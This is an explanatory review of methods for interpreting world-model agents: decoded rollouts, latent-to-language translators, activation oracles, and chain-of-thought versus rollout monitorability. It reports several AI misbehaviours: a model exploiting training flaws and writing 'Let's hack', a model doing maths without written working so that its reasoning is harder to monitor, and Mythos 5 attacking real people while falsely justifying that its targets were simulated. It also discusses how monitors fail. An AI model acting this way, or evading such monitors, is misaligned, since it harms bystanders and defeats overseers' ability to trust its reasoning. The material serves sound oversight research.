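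In Huber's Pac-Man study, the images helped people recognise what each agent was pursuing, but not which agent would score more. Huber and colleagues suggest that people expect an agent that survives longer to collect more points, although an aggressive one can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Judging the strategy required knowledge of the game that the images couldn't provide.

Experience with these methods also comes from settings that are easy to judge. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have tried counterfactual explanations of such agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Anyone can see a crash in a driving game, but for an agent that controls a power grid, the important event might be a small change in voltage whose effects appear hours later, after a 16-step rollout has ended. Where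 a simulator is available, the inspector can run the plan in it and measure the result, as Huber and colleagues did over 50 games to establish which Pac-Man agent scored more.

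## Can latent states be put into words?

A written description is quicker to read and search than a film of a rollout. Researchers have produced such descriptions in four ways, each of which preserves something different:

| Method | What the sentence can preserve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Render the latent state and caption the picture | Whatever the decoder draws and the captioner notices | Anything the picture doesn't show |
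| Train a network to turn latent states into text | Whatever the training descriptions mention | Anything they never mention |
| Fit a fixed list of facts and state those that hold | The listed facts, each with a measurable error rate | Everything off the list |
| Summarise the agent's behaviour | Regularities in what the agent does | The latent state itself |

### When a vector and a sentence mean the same

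Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied agents that learned to coordinate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. Machine translation normally learns from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody has a bilingual text for such vectors. Andreas and colleagues therefore count a translation as good if it gives a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation as the original message. If $x$ is the situation and $m$ the message, the listener's belief is

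$$\beta(x \mid m) \propto p(m \mid x)\, p(x)$$

and the mismatch between a vector $z$ and a sentence $w$ is

$$q(z, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta(\cdot \mid z)\,\Vert\,\beta(\cdot \mid w)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the contexts in which the vector might occur.

Suppose a vector means an 80% chance that a cup ends up on the table and a 20% chance that it ends up on the floor. The accompanying table compares three sentences, using natural logarithms.

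| Sentence | Belief: table | Belief: floor | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup stays on the table" | 90% | 10% | 0.044 |
| "The arm moves" | 50% | 50% | 0.193 |
| "The cup falls" | 10% | 90% | 1.363 |

The first sentence is the best translation, though it overstates the model's confidence. A translator that picked the sentence people use most often in such situations might choose "The arm moves", which is true but uninformative.

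A translation that preserves beliefs may not produce the right action. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, a listener has to pull a lever that matches the size of a hidden shape, and the listener's language has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The closest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but only "few" is sure to make the listener pull the right lever. They chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents. They also proved that, in simple games with rewards between 0 and 1, an average mismatch of $D$ lowers a rational listener's reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. For the cup sentence this limit is 0.30, which is loose.

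In the driving game, the method picked phrases from a list that human players had used. A simulated human listener then guessed which of two situations a car had been in. It was right 57% of the time with the chosen phrases, 50% with random phrases and 77% with messages from human players. The method did better in games about naming colours and birds.

Andreas and colleagues point out that an encoder and decoder can be treated as a sender and a listener, even though a latent state isn't a message. A sentence that translates an imagined future should convey what the model predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. For example, if a rollout shows the robot dropping the cup, "The robot lifts the cup" is a mistranslation, even if the robot actually lifts it.

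### Captioning pictures or reading the latent state

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, compared captioning with direct translation on a real robot arm that picked up cups and bags of crisps. A frozen Dreamer 3 world model predicted 64 steps for each planned movement. For direct translation, they fed every fourth latent state through a linear layer into Llama 3.2, a language model that normally accepts images and text. They fine-tuned Llama to describe details such as which part of the cup the robot grasps. For captioning, GPT-4o described the images without fine-tuning.

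| What the describer received | Describer | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states | Fine-tuned Llama | 82% |
| Latent states encoded from the real future | Fine-tuned Llama | 85% |
| Current image and planned actions only | Fine-tuned Llama | 37% |
| Images decoded from the predicted states | GPT-4o | 35% |
| Images of the real future | GPT-4o | 52% |

The captioner, GPT-4o, misdescribed almost half of the real clips, which accounts for much of the captioning method's failure. Using decoded images instead of real ones lowered accuracy by another 17 percentage points. Only Llama was fine-tuned on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that latent states are easier to describe than pictures. Fine-tuning a captioner on decoded images would make the comparison fairer, and models newer than GPT-4o may do better even without fine-tuning.

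The fine-tuned Llama's drop from 82% to 37% without the world model is more informative because both versions learned from the same recordings. The predicted latent states evidently supplied information that Llama couldn't extract from the image and the planned actions.

This method can hide a world model's mistakes from an inspector, because Wu and colleagues trained the translator on predicted latent states paired with descriptions of what really happened. Suppose the world model always predicts that a bag will slip when the robot holds it by the corner, but real bags never slip. The translator would learn to write "the bag holds" whenever it received those states. The correct description would help the robot, but the inspector wouldn't learn that the world model had predicted a slip.

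The descriptions also helped choose the robot's actions. Llama described six candidate plans, then picked one that suited the user's instruction. Across three tasks, this raised average success from 20% to 73%. With new instructions, such as a warning that the cup's handle was oily, success rose from 40% to 70%. When Llama chose directly from the latent states without first describing them, success was only 57% on the original instructions and 33% on the new ones. Like the pictures in DreamSteer, the descriptions show what the system used to choose, even where they misdescribe the rollout.

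### A translator trained alongside Dreamer

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, start from the problem that nobody can read the sequence of latent states an agent predicts for its plan. Their system, Somniloquy, adds a small translation network to Dreamer 3 and trains both together:

1. The agent records its observations, while the simulator records the true state of the world.
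2. A program with hand-written rules turns each stretch of true states into a sentence.
3. The world model encodes the same stretch into latent states.
4. The translator learns to produce the sentence from those latent states.
5. After training, it receives imagined latent states and describes the plan before the agent acts.

The translator learns from states encoded from real observations, so it has less opportunity than Wu and colleagues' translator to correct the world model's forecasts. It can describe only what the rules cover.

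Barker and Leonetti tested the method by translating 16-step plans, carrying them out and comparing each translation with the rule-based description of what happened. Scores stayed high throughout training in Crafter, where every episode used the same map, but were lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen.

They used BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share. It can give a high score to a serious mistake. If the correct sentence is "the agent picks up the apple" and the translator writes "the agent picks up the knife", the score is

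$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.76$$

An inspector would do better to score the object, the action and the outcome separately.

Barker and Leonetti also tested whether translations convey uncertainty, using a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to random places. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and compared each destination's frequency in the translations with its true probability. The two matched only approximately, but some error is unavoidable with 30 samples. With two equally likely destinations, even a perfect model and translator would give frequencies that were off by about 7 percentage points on average.

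Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a bad translation from a bad forecast. As with decoded images, an inspector could help separate the two by comparing the translation of the imagined states with a translation of the states encoded from what really happened.

In another experiment, Barker and Leonetti tested the translations by optimising for them. They froze the world model and trained new policies inside it, rewarding each one when the translation of its imagined states contained a phrase such as "go to the red key". After 100 updates, all four policies reached the right object in every test in the real environment. Because the policies could have learned to exploit translation errors, this is good evidence that the translations were accurate, though only for a few objects in one small, fixed room.

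By default, Somniloquy lets the translation loss change the world model, so the agent it describes is no longer an ordinary Dreamer. The translations were about as good when Barker and Leonetti kept the loss from changing the world model, and that setup is better for inspecting an existing agent.

### Stating facts from a fixed list

An inspector can also train a probe for each fact of interest and insert the results into a template. The Sokoban probes that Bush and colleagues trained could fill in sentences such as "The agent will next push the box on this square upward". Each part of the sentence then has its own error rate, unlike in free text. But a description that combines more facts is more likely to contain an error. If ten facts are each correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time.

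*Grounded World Model* (2026) makes the list of phrases easy to change. Its world model learns to predict future latent states in the space of a frozen vision encoder, taken from a model trained to match videos with text. A frozen readout then turns an imagined future into a vector that can be compared with the vector for a phrase. The robot uses this comparison to choose the plan whose predicted result best matches an instruction, but an inspector could compare one imagined future with many phrases. Some phrase will always score highest, even if none fits, so the list should include opposites such as "the cup falls" and "the cup stays on the table". The method depends on an encoder that already learned from language, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary Dreamer agent.

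### Describing an agent from the outside

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain an agent's actions without examining its internals. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent's actions. For each decision, they give a language model the rules along the tree's path, such as "room 3 is unexplored", and ask it to explain the action using those rules.

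The main test was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some engineers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. Sometimes both kinds would make the same move. GPT-4 tended to assume that the engineer was there to clear rubble. For the exploring engineers, it identified the strategy correctly in 90% of these ambiguous cases when given the tree's rules, but in none when given only examples of the agent's behaviour.

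Twenty-nine people then predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation, which would raise 50% accuracy to 80%. The tree-based explanations worked about as well as those by a human expert. The odds were about 14 times as high with them as with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from examples of behaviour, which suggests that the example-based explanations made people's predictions worse. Yet people rated the tree-based and example-based explanations as similarly helpful, and they couldn't reliably spot false statements.

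These explanations can be faithful to what an agent does, but not to how it decides. Two agents that always act alike would get the same description, even if only one imagined the future. The decision tree also needs a list of meaningful variables, as does the causal world model from Yu and colleagues.

### Policies that announce their next action

Some robot policies generate their own descriptions of their next action. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on recordings of a robot pushing blocks around a table. It outputs a short statement, such as which block to push where, along with special tokens that encode the movement.

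They report that producing the action before the statement gave better actions. The evidence is weak because the predicted movements barely matched the expert's in either order. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.04 with the action first and 0.01 with the statement first.

Training rewards the model for statements that match a human caption and for actions that match the expert's movement, but nothing directly rewards it for making the statement and the action match each other. The statement can influence the action only if it comes first. In that case, an inspector can test for influence by changing "left" to "right" in the statement and checking whether the robot's movement changes too.

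### Asking questions about another network's activations

Language-model researchers have trained models to answer open-ended questions about the activations (internal vectors) of another network. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from a target model into a second language model, along with a question in ordinary words. This second model, the oracle, starts as a copy of the target. It learns from about a million examples of tasks that include answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words before or after those that produced the activations.

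The oracle could then report some facts that appeared nowhere in the target's input. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It often gave wrong answers because it hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. One language model describes an activation $h$ in a text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training reduces the error

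$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

where AV writes the description and AR rebuilds the activation. The descriptions let AR recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. They also contained false details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentioned.

Nobody appears to have published an open-ended question-answering system of this kind for an agent with no language training. The closest work is the translator by Wu and colleagues, which reads Dreamer's latent states but learned only to describe a few tasks. One obstacle is that an oracle usually starts as a copy of its target, so that it already uses similar activations, but a copy of Dreamer can't write. Another is that Dreamer's recordings contain no text to predict, so someone would have to describe them first.

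Even switching between language models causes problems. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), building an oracle for a model with a different kind of layer required changes to the training code. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained two describers on activations from Llama. The Llama describer answered 79% of questions about countries' currencies correctly, while the describer from another model family, Ministral, answered none correctly.

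### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A describer can write a fluent, correct sentence without using any information from the latent state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) opens with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine secretly operated by a chess master hidden inside.

To check whether a describer could be answering from its own knowledge, Li and colleagues gave Llama the target's input text and the question, but no activations. On a standard set of factual questions, Llama scored 64%, the same as a describer that received the activations. Those questions therefore couldn't show whether the describer was reading the target's knowledge or using its own.

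They then taught a target model made-up facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, which the describer couldn't know. The describer got none of the answers right. After they taught the describer the same kind of facts, its average accuracy rose to 24%. But when they gave it activations from a target that had never learned those facts, it still scored 27%. Its answers must have come from its own training or from guessing among the few possible answers.

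Later describers do better. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar set of invented people, but with ordinary foods and sports. They got about 14% of answers right on open models, compared with 5% without special training. The improvement shows that some information came from the activations, but most answers were still wrong.

The same problem can affect descriptions of world models. A describer trained on text about kitchens may write that a robot will lift a mug by its handle because people usually do. To test this, an inspector could train a world model in an environment with an odd rule, such as red keys opening only blue doors. A faithful description of its rollouts should reflect this rule, while a describer relying on its training text would probably write that the red key opens the red door.

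### Testing a description

Shuffling latent states among scenes, the test for decoders, works for describers too, as long as the instruction and any images stay the same.

An inspector can also ask people or other models to predict the agent's behaviour from the description without seeing the scene, which might give the answer away. A comparison group should receive descriptions of other episodes. If the first group predicts more accurately, the description contains useful information about behaviour. That information may not have come from the latent state, since the tree-based explanations would pass this test too.

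Rebuilding the latent state from the description tests how much the text preserves. For an agent, the inspector can check whether the actor would make the same choice from the rebuilt state $\hat s$ as from the original $s$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

This matters more than the average error, because a text could describe the scenery correctly but omit the one detail that determines the action. A good result can still mislead if the two networks have developed a private code, in which an ordinary-looking phrase stands for something else. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should break such a code and so reveal it.

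Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice. They rebuilt activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

For a world-model agent, the inspector can edit the latent state instead, for example by moving a ball from left to right, and then check both the new description and the agent's action:

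| | The action changes as expected | The action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The description changes correctly | It reports information the agent uses | It reports information the agent may not use |
| The description stays the same | It misses information the agent uses | The edit may have failed |

The rest of the description should stay the same, except where the ball's new position affects it. The inspector should repeat the test for each kind of fact, because a describer can report some kinds reliably and miss others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations related to a concept can make an oracle worse at reporting that concept. When a description doesn't mention a hazard, that is reassuring only if the same describer has reported similar hazards that were known to be present.

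## Do imagined futures reveal reasons as written reasoning does?

When a language model works through a problem in writing before it acts, people can read the text without training a describer. Developers monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A world-model agent's closest equivalent to a chain of thought is a rendered rollout.

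### When written reasoning is informative

A chain of thought is most informative when the model couldn't have solved the problem without it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this happens in transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer computes its next word, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a word and then reads it as input. If a network can carry out five steps that each depend on the last before it has to write something, a calculation with fifty such steps has to pass through the text at least nine times.

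People can usually understand a model's written reasoning because the model learned to write from human language, but a model could in principle give words private meanings.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in writing. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy problem even though it could answer without doing so. Such text can still expose misbehaviour. For example, models caught exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack". But if a model doesn't need the text, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that it is behaving well. Even on hard problems, the text may contain only part of the reasoning, and some harmful actions need little reasoning.

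### Scoring a chain of thought

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a language model to score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. It gets 4 for legibility if the person who asked the question could easily follow all of it, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. It gets 4 for coverage if that person could get from the text to the answer without adding any important step.

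They score only hard problems that the model solved. On easy problems, the model may have written the text to justify an answer it had already reached. On problems it failed, poor text might reflect confusion rather than hidden reasoning. Five models from 2025 scored 97% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage. Neither score measures faithfulness, because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it.

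By late 2026, leading models' written reasoning was still largely readable, but it had become a less reliable guide to what they were doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, although the company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,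 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Scoring a rollout

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The table shows how they apply to written reasoning and to imagined futures.

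| Condition | Written reasoning | Rendered rollout |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs it for complex tasks | True of long chains of steps, but less so as models do more without writing | True of a planner's latent rollouts, but Dreamer acts without any |
| People can read it | Mostly, with some drift into odd wording | Yes, if the outcome is visible |
| It reflects the real computation | Not always | Not always, and the decoder can add or omit details |
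| A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour | Often, though some models can evade monitors when told to | Only if the harm appears within the rollout |
| It helps more than watching actions alone | Yes, in earlier studies | Little tested |

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which readable text can fail to reflect a model's computation, and each has a counterpart in world-model agents. First, a model may reach an answer and then write a justification for it, just as an inspector may render a rollout after Dreamer has already acted. Second, a model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Similarly, the world action models that Zhou and colleagues tested needed the first pass of video generation but hardly the finished picture. Third, a model's choice of words may carry hidden information, and a video model's actions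 can depend on patches of background that a viewer would ignore.

Researchers test for hidden information in text by rewording it without changing its apparent meaning and checking whether the model's performance drops. The same test works for DreamSteer, which chooses actions by scoring decoded images. An inspector could change the lighting or background in those images and check whether the ranking of the proposed actions changes.

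A rollout's coverage is usually much lower than its legibility. Suppose a delivery robot's rollout shows it taking a short corridor and knocking over a plant. Anyone can follow what happens, but to work out the robot's decision from the rollout, they have to supply the reason for taking that corridor.

An inspector can also limit the analysis to hard problems, as Emmons does. If a planner makes the same choice when it looks only one step ahead, the later frames weren't necessary for that decision. Longer rollouts deserve more weight when shortening them changes the choice.

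### Two agents, one film

A world model predicts observations $x$ from a state $s$ and a sequence of actions $a$:

$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid s_t,\, a_{t:t+H-1})$$

The agent's reward doesn't appear in this expression. Two robots could have the same world model even if one gains a point when a plant falls over and the other loses a point. If an inspector rendered each robot's prediction of what would happen if it took the short corridor, the two films would be identical. They would show the expected consequence, but not whether the robot's training favours, opposes or ignores it.

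In practice, two agents trained with opposite rewards wouldn't have exactly the same world model, because Dreamer's reward head helps shape the latent state and the agents would gather different experience. But predicting a reward of $-r$ takes the same information as predicting $r$, so reversing the sign of the reward head's output turns one predictor into the other without changing any picture. A robot that has knocked over many plants may predict their fall more accurately, which would be a faint clue to its reward, but a clumsy robot could have gained the same experience by accident.

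If each robot's own actor chose the actions, the films would differ, because one robot would head for the plant and the other would avoid it. This difference is evidence about their aims, but it is the same kind of evidence as watching them move through a real corridor. The rollout's practical advantage is that the inspector can see the behaviour before it happens, including in situations too dangerous to stage.

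A rollout can also help distinguish accidents from foreseen damage, which often look the same from behaviour alone. If the model predicted that the plant would stay upright, the damage was probably a mistake. If it predicted the fall, that information was available to a planner, which may not have scored it. Foreseeing an outcome is also different from aiming for it. The policy studied in *GreenWAM*, for example, often predicted its own failures and acted anyway.

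### Adding the rejected plans and their values

One reply to this argument is that an inspector can look at more than the film. The chosen plan, the rejected plans and their predicted values together might show what the agent is pursuing. Suppose the delivery robot compares two plans:

| Plan | Arrives after | Plant | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 10 seconds | Falls | 90 |
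| Long corridor | 14 seconds | Stays upright | 86 |

The robot takes the short corridor. A robot with the opposite reward would give these plans values of −90 and −86 and take the long corridor. The values therefore distinguish the two robots, although each plan's film is the same for both.

They don't show where the difference of 4 points comes from. Let $T$ be the arrival time in seconds, and let $F$ be 1 if the plant falls and 0 otherwise. Here are three reward formulas that fit both values exactly, along with their predictions for a third plan, in which the robot waits for four seconds and then takes the short corridor:

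| Formula | Short corridor | Long corridor | Wait, then short corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 - T$ | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| $86 + 4F$ | 90 | 86 | 90 |
| $114 - 2T - 4F$ | 90 | 86 | 82 |

The first robot gets points for speed, and the plant doesn't affect its score. The second gets points only for knocking the plant over. The third loses points if the plant falls, but gets more than that for arriving early. All three predict the same values for the original plans, so they choose the same one.

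The third plan separates them because it changes the arrival time without changing what happens to the plant. The robot would never need to carry it out, because the inspector can feed the plan's actions to the world model and read the predicted value at the end. This is the best case for the reply, because a world model allows experiments on an agent's preferences that would be slow or harmful in the real world.

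The inspector still has to suspect that the plant matters, because if every test plan leaves it standing, the three robots may look like couriers that differ only in how much they gain from speed. Real scenes also contain many more than two relevant features, and the test plans have to vary each one separately. An unusual plan may lead to states that were rare in the value head's training data, so its estimate could be wrong.

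Dreamer's actor doesn't use the value head to choose actions, so the value head could assign a low value to a falling plant while the actor keeps heading for it. An inspector should therefore also check whether the actor's action probabilities change with the plant.

A language model could distinguish the three cases in one sentence, such as "The plant will fall, but arriving early matters more". That sentence would save the inspector a lot of work if it were faithful.

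### Forecasts can be checked

A rollout contains predictions that an inspector can compare with what happens. If the robot takes the short corridor, the next camera images will show whether the plant fell. Over many decisions, the inspector can also check the model's probabilities, since a plant should fall about 30% of the time when the robot carries out plans for which 30% of sampled rollouts show a falling plant. But if a language model writes that it chose the corridor because it was quicker, no later observation can settle whether that was its reason.

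Training also shapes imagined futures and written reasoning differently. A world model's prediction loss penalises a wrong forecast even if the error would reassure a viewer. When developers train a reasoning model only on its final answers, its written reasoning can contain any argument, even a bad one, that leads to a rewarded answer.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity evaluation in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Someone who read only its reasoning might have mistaken the attack for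 an honest error.

Rollouts can be distorted too. For example, planners tend to choose plans whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic. Korbak and colleagues warn that training that directly shapes a language model's reasoning text can make the text less faithful, and developers could create the same problem with rollouts. If they penalised a driving agent for rollouts that show crashes, the agent might learn to drive more safely, or its world model might learn to leave crashes out of its rollouts.

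An inspector can check the agent's forecast only for the plan it carries out, and this is the most serious limit on checking. The robot never takes the long corridor, so the forecast for that plan goes untested. Yet the inspector needs the forecasts for rejected plans to work out what the agent prefers. Those forecasts may also be the least accurate, since they concern actions the agent seldom takes. The inspector can test them in a simulator, or in a real trial if the rejected plan is safe.

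### What pictures leave out

A single rollout can't show some reasons, such as the conditional plan "If the door is locked, I'll go round the back". Each rollout shows the door either locked or open, so the inspector has to compare several to notice the rule. With three independent uncertainties of this kind, there are eight combinations to watch. The inspector can make sure that each appears by editing the starting state, but has to know which uncertainties matter.

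An agent's beliefs about other people are also hard to show in a rollout. If a robot passes a guard who is looking the other way, the frames could be identical whether the agent's model represents the guard as distracted or as deceived by something the robot did earlier. A probe might recover what the guard knows if the latent state records it and the researchers have recordings labelled with the guard's knowledge.

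Abstract aims raise a similar difficulty. A robot might work slowly to save power, to avoid attention or to comply with a rule, and its imagined future could look the same in all three cases. Written reasoning can also state the cause of an action. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A rollout of the same transfer would show the money leaving the account but not the influence of the website. To find that influence, an inspector would have to remove the instruction and see whether the agent still made the transfer.

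Pictures convey exact physical detail better than text does. A decoded frame can show how close a gripper will come to the rim of a glass, which a written plan would probably omit.

### Language models that reason in vectors

Some experimental language models replace the written steps with latent states. After reading a question, such a model feeds an internal vector back in as its next input, repeats this several times and then writes only the answer. This process resembles a rollout because the model computes a series of latent states without new outside input. But these states don't have to predict a future observation, so researchers can't check them against one.

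In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared latent and written reasoning in models built from a one-billion-parameter language model. They added a hint to some questions, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. The monitors had to detect this reliance after seeing only the version with the hint.

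The next table gives approximate results for the model with written reasoning and for CODI, one of two models with latent reasoning. Each score is the chance that a monitor ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.50. "New" means a dataset that the monitor wasn't trained on.

| What the monitor read | Maths | New maths | General questions | New general questions |
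|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Internal states, written-reasoning model | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI's answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI's latent states, converted to words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI's internal states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Converting CODI's latent states to words nearly closed the gap with written reasoning in maths but didn't help on general questions. This is probably because the answer constrains the reasoning more tightly in maths. When the written-reasoning model relied on a hint in maths, its answer contradicted its own last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On general questions, it could usually write a plausible case for whatever the hint suggested.

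Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to internal states matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their results support this for small models and one kind of hint. They had trained the models to rely on hints, which may have made the reliance easier to detect. Most of the monitors were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they had to detect. A good score therefore doesn't mean a person could read the converted words, many of which were noisy or repetitive. A developer who doesn't yet know what misbehaviour to look for would get much less help from such a monitor than from readable text.

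Even readable latent states can mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two patterns that earlier researchers took as signs of reasoning. In Coconut, a model that learns to replace written steps with vectors, the latent states for a graph puzzle seemed to hold several possible routes and then narrow them down. In CODI, the latent states for arithmetic problems seemed to contain intermediate results.

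Aswal and colleagues trained a control model that used fixed, learned tokens instead of the vectors that Coconut feeds back into itself. The control showed the same narrowing pattern on the graph puzzle. On arithmetic, its states matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although it solved fewer problems. The patterns therefore don't show that the models were reasoning through their latent states.

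The researchers then removed the latent states, or the control's tokens, before the models answered. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Graph puzzle, intact | Graph puzzle, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, with training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
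| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut solved the graph puzzle almost equally well without the latent states that appeared to show it searching, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell sharply when such states were removed. The puzzle result doesn't prove that the model made no use of them, because it may have a second way to solve the puzzle. Some of its puzzle answers did change when Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the directions in its latent states that most affected its training loss.

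They conclude that people should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". The same caution applies to rollouts. Fonseca and colleagues decoded the dreams of a foraging agent. A matched control would be an agent with the same world model whose actor never trained on rollouts. If the control's dreams looked the same, the dreams couldn't explain why the original agent forages well.

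### Could a readable world model be enough?

Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that perfect access to an advanced AI's world model could be sufficient for making the AI safe, even if its plans and values stayed unreadable. The example of the two robots doesn't undermine this argument, because people would use the world model to specify a new aim and wouldn't need it to reveal what the AI already wants.

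According to Ruthenis, a central difficulty in aligning AI is that people care about abstract things, while developers can most easily reward what they can measure. A readable world model would contain the AI's own concepts for those abstract things. Developers could then use a concept in one of three ways:

1. Retrain the existing AI to pursue it.
2. Discard everything except the world model and train a new policy inside it, with a reward based on the concept.
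3. Write a search procedure by hand that uses the world model to pursue it.

Small versions of the last two routes already exist. Barker and Leonetti's policies learned to reach named objects inside a frozen Dreamer world model, and LeWorldModel's planner is a hand-written search. The third route has the problem seen on PushT, where the search score can rank plans badly even if the latent state contains the right information. A powerful search would also look for any state that the model mistakes for the desired one.

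Ruthenis expects world models to be easier to read than plans or values for two reasons. First, the natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some ways of summarising the world are so efficient that different minds will converge on them, which would make many of an AI's concepts familiar to people. Second, if many parts of the AI use the same world model, the concepts in that model need a consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could read the whole model instead of deciphering it feature by feature.

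Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence for a unified world model is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the Tower as being there but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis also separates an AI's store of concepts from the engine that simulates particular situations, and is less confident that people could read the simulations. Rollouts come from such an engine, so researchers who decode them learn little about the store of abstract concepts, which Ruthenis's argument mainly relies on.

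One reader of the essay objects that an AI may have several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that its training determines which distinctions it learns. To find a good goal, developers would then have to control how the AI learns its world model as well as read it. Ruthenis answers that this may be true of "human values" but expects other targets, such as an AI's willingness to accept correction, to be more clearly defined. PokeWorld supports the reader's point on a small scale. Probes couldn't find stiffness in models trained only to predict future latent states, and a developer can't direct an agent toward a quantity that its world model never learned.

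Another reader thinks retraining the existing AI is the least promising route and prefers to build a new policy whose only information about the world comes from a model people understand. This would avoid carrying over unwanted aims from the original AI, but the policy could still exploit errors in the model.

A third reader is optimistic about finding concepts for objects such as chairs but doubts that the methods used to build world models would capture human values. The reader thinks many approaches could work for simple objects once the data is good enough. For values, the most feasible approach the reader knows of is to infer them from behaviour, but too many different values could explain the same behaviour. In the delivery robot example, three different rewards explained the same choice.
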